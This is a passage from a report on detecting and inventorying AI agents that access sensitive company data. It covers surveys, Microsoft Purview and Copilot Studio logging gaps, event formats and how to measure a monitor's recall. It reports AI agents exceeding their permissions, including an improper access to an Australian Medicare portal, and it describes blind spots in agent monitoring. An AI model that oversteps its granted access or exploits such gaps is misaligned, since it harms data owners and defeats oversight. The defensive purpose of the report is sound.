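*OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described new safeguards at a parliamentary hearing in October. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unplanned way. According to Infobae, he said this allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. This would be a great improvement, but it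 is OpenAI's own account of one case, and an alarm doesn't necessarily stop the agent.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. On 10 November, Albanese said AI companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents under a law the government would introduce in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty to report should shorten delays like the 30 days in this case, but only for accesses the company has detected.

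### Three surveys of how often companies notice

Three surveys published in 2026 asked IT and security staff about such incidents. Companies that sell related security products were involved in all three.

*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 IT and security professionals, found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. The alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practices, ran the survey online in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

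Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said in the same announcement that such violations were routine for nine in ten organisations. He seems to have counted everyone except the 8% who said their agents never exceed their permissions. Some of those he counted may have seen only one case, or may not have known whether there had been any. The 53% figure is safer to quote, though the answers are now a year old.

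The alliance's second survey, with the DLP vendor Jazz, covered DLP in general, not only AI agents. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* reports that it had more than 433 respondents and came out on 13 October. DLP tools had blocked the data before it left in only 16% of reported detections, and just over a third of incidents were discovered after the data had left. The 16% doesn't account for undetected leaks. A company that detected 100 leaks, blocked 16 of them and missed another 100 would have blocked 8% of the total.

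Delinea, which sells access-control products, asked organisations about the most recent time an AI tool or agent had reached data outside its intended scope. Fewer than one in five had detected it as it happened, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, and respondents often said detection took a day or longer. The article gives no sample size. About 51% said they check AI access against policy in real time, far more than the share that detected the latest case as it happened. One likely reason is that a policy check can confirm that an agent is allowed to open a file without showing that its task requires the file.

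Delinea's question also leaves out accesses that companies never discovered, because respondents could describe only the latest case they knew about. If companies never discover most improper accesses, the true share caught as they happen is much lower than one in five. Some employees had also seen an AI tool access more than they expected and never reported it, so their security teams may not have known.

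For the same reason, a survey can make good monitoring look bad. Suppose two companies each have 100 improper accesses a year, and one detects 60 while the other detects 5. The first reports twelve times as many incidents because its monitoring is better, even though its agents behave no worse. Surveying more companies doesn't fix this, because respondents still leave out whatever they haven't noticed. If somebody had asked Services Australia in July 2026 whether an AI agent had improperly accessed its data, an honest answer would have been that it knew of no such case.

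A company could test its own monitoring by instructing agents to make 100 improper reads of harmless files that carry a payroll label, without telling the analysts, and counting how many of the reads raise an alert. If 30 do, recall is about 30% for reads of that kind. It may be lower for real improper reads, particularly reads of files that nobody has labelled.

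## Covering low-code and high-code agents together

A company that ran such a test only on its Copilot Studio agents would learn little about the agents its developers wrote in code, because the two kinds leave different records and can be checked at different points.

| | Low-code agent, such as the HR assistant | High-code agent, such as the reporting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Often somebody in the department that uses it | Software developers |
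| Where to find it | The vendor's inventory, which adds it automatically | The cloud provider's list of running programs, sometimes with nothing to mark it as an agent |
| Who owns it | One employee, usually the builder | A team, which only the code repository may name |
| Records that exist by default | The platform's audit records | The cloud's audit logs, where logging is on, but no prompts or tool calls |
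| Where a check can go | Where the vendor provides an interface | Anywhere in the code, or in a gateway |
| How changes reach users | The builder publishes a new version | Usually a code review, then an automated deployment |

Claude Code fits neither category well. Anthropic wrote the program and decided which fields it logs, as a low-code vendor does, but the program exports nothing until someone turns on exporting.

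### Records the vendor fixes and records developers add

Every Copilot Studio agent produces Purview records with the same fields, so a rule that works for the HR assistant will usually work for the company's other Copilot Studio agents. But a fault in the vendor's logging affects all of them at once, and the customer can't repair it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) documents such a fault. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, changed a test agent's settings and found that four kinds of change left no audit record, although Microsoft's documentation listed them. These included changes to an agent's authentication and to who could use it. Microsoft had fixed this by 5 October, but in November the researchers found that two of the four were again missing. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the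 problem. Somebody may therefore have changed the HR assistant's authentication even if an investigator finds no record of it. A company can test its own logging by making a harmless change of each kind every month and checking whether a record arrives.

The uniformity also doesn't extend beyond the product. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* describes one engineer's test of whether Purview logs administrators' actions, such as blocking an agent. Purview logged these actions for Copilot Studio agents, but not for Microsoft's prebuilt agents, SharePoint agents or other vendors' agents.

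The reporting agent's developers, by contrast, can record the request, the query and the columns it returned in a single entry. If they don't, the company has only BigQuery's log and no evidence about the task. For agents built with its Agent Framework, Microsoft offers a ready-made component that passes prompts and responses to Purview and applies the company's DLP rules, but each team has to add it. High-code agents usually go through an automated deployment, so a company can make the deployment fail when the logging component is missing.

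### Microsoft's list of misconfigurations

In February 2026, Microsoft published ten common misconfigurations of Copilot Studio agents, with ready-made searches that find them through Defender:

1. The builder has shared the agent with the whole organisation or with very broad groups.
2. The agent doesn't require users to sign in.
3. The agent makes direct web requests with risky settings, such as an unencrypted connection.
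4. The agent can email outside addresses, or addresses that the model chooses.
5. The agent, or one of its connections or actions, has gone unused.
6. The agent uses its builder's credentials.
7. The agent's configuration contains a password or key.
8. The agent has MCP tools, which can give it undocumented access if nobody reviews them.
9. The agent chooses its own steps but has no instructions.
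10. The agent's owner has left or has a disabled account.

These searches examine an agent's settings, so they find agents that could expose data rather than accesses that have happened. Some faults are much worse together, such as when an agent uses its builder's credentials and is also shared with everyone. Separate searches would find each fault, so a security team should combine the results by agent. Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent that reads an internal database through an MCP tool and requires no sign-in, and counts more than half of the ten risks in it.

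Datadog Security Labs points out that Purview records conversations with Copilot Studio agents only for authenticated users. If a user has not signed in, the security team would have neither the user's name nor a record of the conversation.

Microsoft's post is inconsistent about which credentials tools use by default. It says that certain tools use the builder's, but also that tools use the end user's. The search is a more reliable way to find out which credentials a particular agent uses. The post doesn't give the number of agents with each fault, so a company can't use it to estimate how many it will find.

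High-code agents can have many of the same faults, including keys written into the code and services whose owner has left. The searches don't cover these agents because they read settings stored by Copilot Studio. A company needs code scanners and reviews of cloud permissions to find these faults in high-code agents.

### What Purview covers for each type of agent

Microsoft publishes a table of the agents that Purview supports. It has ticks for both information protection and compliance for Copilot Studio agents, Foundry agents and Entra-registered agents. A footnote limits the information protection for Copilot Studio and Foundry to four functions: classification, sensitivity labels, DLP and the detection of risky behaviour by insiders. Entra-registered agents have no footnote. More detailed pages for Copilot Studio, Foundry and Entra-registered applications give the conditions:

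| Type of agent | What the company has to do | What a DLP rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Turn on pay-as-you-go billing if the agent is on a non-Microsoft channel | Stop agents in Teams, SharePoint and Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing SharePoint files with a chosen label |
| Foundry | Turn on Purview for Foundry, and include the user's identity in each call | Block prompts with chosen kinds of sensitive data, if developers connect the agent to Purview |
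| Entra-registered | Register the application, build Purview's development kit into it and turn on pay-as-you-go billing | Block prompts with chosen kinds of sensitive data, if developers connect the agent to Purview |

Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* rates coverage as "Full" for Entra-registered agents and "Partial" for the other two types. A company could easily misread the "Full" rating, because those agents also depend most on developers' work. A DLP rule for Copilot Studio can stop the HR assistant from reaching the labelled salary spreadsheet, but a DLP rule that checks prompts wouldn't stop the reporting agent from reaching the salary table, because a prompt like "Count staff by department" contains nothing sensitive.

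If the company rebuilt the reporting agent in Foundry, Purview's data security policies wouldn't apply to its monthly run, because the run has no user and so wouldn't meet the condition about the user's identity. The run would still appear in Purview's audit log and activity views. The agent now runs on Google Cloud, where it belongs to none of the three types unless the company registers it in Entra and its developers add the kit.

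New agents can also start work before any policy applies to them. When somebody creates an agent instance in Agent 365, auditing and classification begin automatically, but an administrator has to add the instance to each DLP policy. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* warns that an agent can be active for months without that coverage, with no alert about the gap. A company can find the agents it missed by comparing a complete list of its agents with the membership of its policies.

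### Assembling an inventory

No single source lists every agent, so a company has to combine several.

**Platform registries** are the easiest place to start. According to Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory*, the inventory lists all agents made in Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, including drafts but not older "classic" chatbots. A new agent appears within 15 minutes. Microsoft says the inventory can also show each Copilot Studio agent's current owner, sign-in method and connectors, and whether the user or the builder supplies each connection, though some of these fields are still in preview. The inventory describes the published version of an agent, so a connector added to a draft won't appear yet.

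Microsoft's broader list is the Agent 365 registry, which Copilot Studio agents enter automatically, according to Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry*. Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) reports that Microsoft set 1 May 2026 as the retirement date for an earlier registry in Entra. Companies with scripts that still use the Entra registry should check that those scripts work.

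**Cloud resources** include deployed agents, containers and functions. A preview feature called registry sync copies lists of agents into Agent 365 from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. An administrator has to start each sync, although Microsoft promises scheduled syncs later. On Google Cloud, the feature requests permission to list "reasoning engines", the resource type of the company's reporting agent. If developers moved that agent to Cloud Run, the sync would probably miss it, and the company would need to search its containers.

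The sync needs powerful credentials. The Amazon key in Microsoft's instructions can run and delete agents as well as list them, and the Google key can delete them. Anyone who stole the Amazon key could use it to run the company's agents, so the company should protect and monitor the connection as carefully as the agents.

**Application permissions** list the programs that employees or administrators have allowed to read company data. The list can reveal an outside AI tool that is connected to SharePoint but missing from every registry. It also includes ordinary software such as calendar plug-ins, so somebody has to decide which entries are agents.

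**Endpoint scans** look for agent programs, their processes and their MCP settings on employees' computers. In *Shadow AI Agents*, Borah (2026) argues that older discovery methods miss agents in code editors, browser sessions and personal accounts, and says 47% of companies' AI use is through personal accounts. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents, and gives no source for the figure. The general point is sound, since a coding agent that an employee installs and pays for personally won't appear in any company registry.

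Network logs can help find such agents. The Internet-Draft by Iqbal reports that 57 of 525 network sessions at one company belonged to Cursor, an AI code editor outside the company's AI governance. The draft claims to have identified all of Cursor's traffic, but it describes no independent count to check this against, and the logs cover only 28 minutes.

The three payroll agents would appear in different places:

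| Source | HR assistant | Reporting agent | Claude Code on Ruth's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Platform inventory | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 365 registry | Yes | After a registry sync | Perhaps, if Microsoft's discovery tools find it |
| Google Cloud's list of agents | No | Yes | No |
| Entra's application list | Yes, if it has an Entra identity | Only if somebody registered it | Only if it signs in through Entra |
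| Endpoint scan | No | No | Yes |

### When one agent has several entries

The HR assistant could appear in three of these sources, so adding the lists together could count it three times. Microsoft warns that its own products give different totals because the Power Platform inventory includes drafts, while the Microsoft 365 admin center includes agents from Microsoft and other vendors.

Names are a poor basis for matching, since two offices may each have an agent called "HR assistant". A safer procedure is:

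1. Merge entries that share a reliable identifier. For a Copilot Studio agent, this can be its Entra agent ID, or its environment's ID together with its own ID there. Agent Builder agents have no Entra identifiers, so only the second method works for them.
2. For the remaining entries, look for the same owner, account and connections, and have a person confirm each match.
3. Keep test and production copies as separate entries under one parent, because they may connect to different data.
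4. Keep every identifier in the merged entry. An investigator may start from an Entra ID in one log and a Google account in another.

Merging two different agents into one entry does more harm than leaving a duplicate, because it removes a real agent from the list, and nobody will check whether a policy covers it. A duplicate only inflates the count by one.

The company also has to decide what counts as one agent. If 300 employees use Claude Code, the inventory could have one entry or 300. Separate entries are better for detecting access to sensitive data, because Ruth's copy can reach payroll files and most of the others can't.

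Each entry also needs an owner, but some owner fields are misleading. For automated workflows (flows), Microsoft's inventory shows the flow's creator, even after someone else takes it over.

### A minimum common event

To apply one rule to all three agents, a monitor has to convert their records to a common event. Eight fields are enough for most rules about sensitive data:

- **Agent:** the agent that made the attempt.
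- **Requester:** the person or program that asked for the work.
- **Resource:** the file, table or record, with the columns if the source lists them.
- **Sensitivity:** the label or tag on the resource.
- **Action:** read, copy or change.
- **Outcome:** allowed or denied.
- **Time:** when the attempt happened, in one time zone.
- **Trace identifier:** a value that links the attempt to the agent's other steps.

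The three payroll reads would convert as follows, using the invented values from earlier examples. The Claude Code column assumes that an administrator has turned on tool details.

| Field | HR assistant (Purview) | Reporting agent (BigQuery) | Claude Code (its own log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | CopilotStudio.CustomEngine.5b1f… | reasoningEngines/4471 | Claude Code |
| Requester | sam.reed | Unknown | ruth.adeyemi |
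| Resource | Salaries 2026.xlsx | hr.salaries: name, department, salary | /payroll/salaries_2026.csv |
| Sensitivity | Highly Confidential | Pay data, from the company's column tags | Unknown |
| Action | Read | Read | Read |
| Outcome | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Time | 09:14 | 06:00:04 | 10:14 |
| Trace identifier | The conversation's thread ID | Unknown | 7e1b… |

The times aren't quite equivalent, because Microsoft defines Purview's CreationTime as the time the log was generated, which may be later than the read. A rule that depends on the exact order of events should allow for this delay.

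The conversion has to keep "unknown" distinct from "no". The CSV's sensitivity is unknown because the file has no label. If the conversion changed that to "not sensitive", a rule for sensitive files would miss a file containing everyone's salary. The reporting agent's requester is also unknown at first, because BigQuery recorded only the agent's account. Once an investigator has checked the agent's schedule and found that nobody requested the run, the value can become "none". Filling in "none" from the start would make a run that an employee had requested look like a scheduled one.

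A blank field in the original record can mean different things depending on the source. An empty status in BigQuery's entry means success, while a missing tool_input in Claude Code's default log means only that Claude Code didn't export the path. The conversion therefore needs a separate rule for blank fields from each source.

The distinction also affects reports to management. Suppose that out of 1,000 accesses, 50 were to sensitive data, 600 to harmless data and 350 to unlabelled data. The company can say that between 5% and 40% involved sensitive data. If it counted unknown as "no", it would report 5%, and the figure would go up as people labelled more files, even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

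### Formats for sharing events

A company could define these eight fields itself, but products from different vendors are easier to combine if they use the same format. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents are one candidate, since they suit traces and many agent frameworks already support them. However, the conventions are still changing. The database vendor Greptime (2026) noted in May 2026 that they remained in "Development" status. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, and version 1.41 split the span for an agent's run into two kinds.

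OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that existing software based on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old field names by default. This avoids breaking existing detection rules, but a rule that looks for `gen_ai.system` would work on an older agent's traces and find nothing in a newer agent's.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added optional fields for AI operations, including the model, its token use and the roles in a conversation. AWS, which helped found the project, says OCSF maintains strict backwards compatibility. If so, detection rules based on OCSF should last longer than those based on OpenTelemetry's current field names.

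OCSF still leaves some choices open. The Agent Observability Standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, records an agent's tool call as an OCSF API activity event. OWASP's basic example puts the agent in the field for the acting user, with the type "AI Agent". A company that copied this for the HR assistant would have to put Sam Reed's name in another field, and a second company might choose a different field. Rules written for human users would also match the agent unless they checked the type.

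Iqbal's draft comes closest to covering the eight fields. It has named fields for the user, the agent, the data's classification, the time and a correlation identifier. But it is only an individual proposal, and the December 2025 version expired on 25 June 2026. It also defines data_classification as a level such as "confidential" and data_category as a type such as source code, yet its example of a data access puts "source_code" in the classification field. The same example has no field for whether the access succeeded, because the draft treats policy decisions as separate events.

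Microsoft's security product Sentinel adds another format, a table of agent events with its own field names. One field keeps the agent's type as the source reported it. This is good practice for any conversion, because the original value is still available if somebody later finds a mistake in the mapping.

For now, the most practical choice is to store access events in OCSF and include the OpenTelemetry trace identifier in each one. Security tools can then use the more stable format, and an investigator can still find the matching trace.

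### One vendor's suite, an independent product or the data store

Microsoft is the clearest proponent of managing agents through one vendor's suite. It describes the Agent 365 registry as a complete inventory that includes Foundry agents, Copilot Studio agents and unregistered "shadow" agents. Microsoft (2026) argues that security teams need to know which cloud agents are running across all platforms, which models they use and what resources they access. The suite has an advantage for companies that mostly use Microsoft products because the agent's identity, the file's label and the audit record come from the same vendor and already work together.

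The advantage shrinks outside Microsoft's products. Microsoft says registry sync brings in external agents and their metadata, and that deletion is the first action it supports on them. The reporting agent's entry in Agent 365 would therefore help the company count and manage the agent, but wouldn't by itself show that the agent had read the salary table.

Independent vendors offer one product for several platforms. Zenity's *AI Agent Security & Governance Platform* claims to cover agents in SaaS, in the cloud, in custom code and on endpoints, with no blind spots between teams or tools. Palo Alto Networks' *Protect AI Agent Workflows on Low-Code or No-Code Platforms* makes a similar claim for agents "regardless of how the agents were developed", and names Copilot Studio, Bedrock, Vertex AI and VoiceFlow. Neither vendor gives error rates or results by type of agent.

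An independent product could save the company from writing the same payroll rule three times, but it still depends on the information each platform provides. When Copilot Studio uses an outside service to check a tool call, it sends the same information whichever vendor runs the service. If developers never recorded a prompt in a high-code agent's trace, no vendor can add it. A buyer should therefore ask which records the product uses for each of the company's agents, then test it on one agent of each kind.

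The remaining approach is to monitor the data store, regardless of which agent makes the request. Google's general BigQuery detectors work this way, as did the search of Salesforce's query logs after the Drift theft. This approach doesn't require a complete inventory of agents. If an unknown agent reads the salary table, BigQuery still logs the query and the account.

Zenity objects to relying on any one view, arguing that an agent with correct permissions can still cause a breach and that security teams need to know what the agent was trying to do. The objection is fair for the payroll reads, since BigQuery's entry doesn't contain the request to count staff. Data-store monitoring also can't follow copies, such as Ruth's export or a spreadsheet synced to an outside tool.

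Even so, a company with limited time should start with the stores that hold its most sensitive data. It probably has only a few payroll systems but may have hundreds of agents, and a rule on the salary table applies to every agent, including those added later. The suite or the independent product can then identify the task and requester behind any access that looks wrong. Ruth's CSV needs separate endpoint monitoring whichever product the company buys.

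### Recall by type of agent

A single recall figure can hide a serious weakness in one kind of agent. Suppose a company has 900 low-code agents and 100 high-code agents, and tests each with one improper read. Its monitor catches 90% of the reads by low-code agents and 40% of those by high-code agents. If each agent counts equally, the average is

(900 × 90% + 100 × 40%) / 1,000 = 85%

A manager who sees only the 85% figure cannot tell that the monitor missed 60 of the 100 reads by high-code agents. Those agents may also have access to the largest databases.

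The average depends on how the company counts. If each high-code agent makes nine times as many improper reads as each low-code agent, each group makes 900. The monitor then catches 810 + 360 = 1,170 of 1,800, or 65%, although its catch rate for each group is unchanged.

Trying to raise the average can also direct effort to the wrong place. Improving recall for low-code agents from 90% to 93% raises the average by 2.7 points. Improving recall for high-code agents from 40% to 60% raises it by only 2 points and probably takes much more work, since several teams have to change their code. A security team trying to raise the average would sensibly work on low-code agents and leave the larger weakness, high-code detection, unaddressed.

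The test needs enough reads from each type of agent. If the company splits 100 test reads in proportion to its agents, only 10 come from high-code agents. If the monitor catches 4 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on high-code agents runs from 12% to 74%. With 100 reads by high-code agents and 40 caught, the interval narrows to about 30% to 50%. The same applies to other divisions, such as labelled and unlabelled files, or cloud and endpoint agents.

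The test leaves out agents missing from the inventory. If the company has another 50 unlisted high-code agents and the monitor covers only listed ones, the monitor would catch 40 of 150 reads, or 27%, instead of 40%. The company can look for some of the missing agents by comparing the accounts in BigQuery's log with those in its inventory and investigating any without a match.
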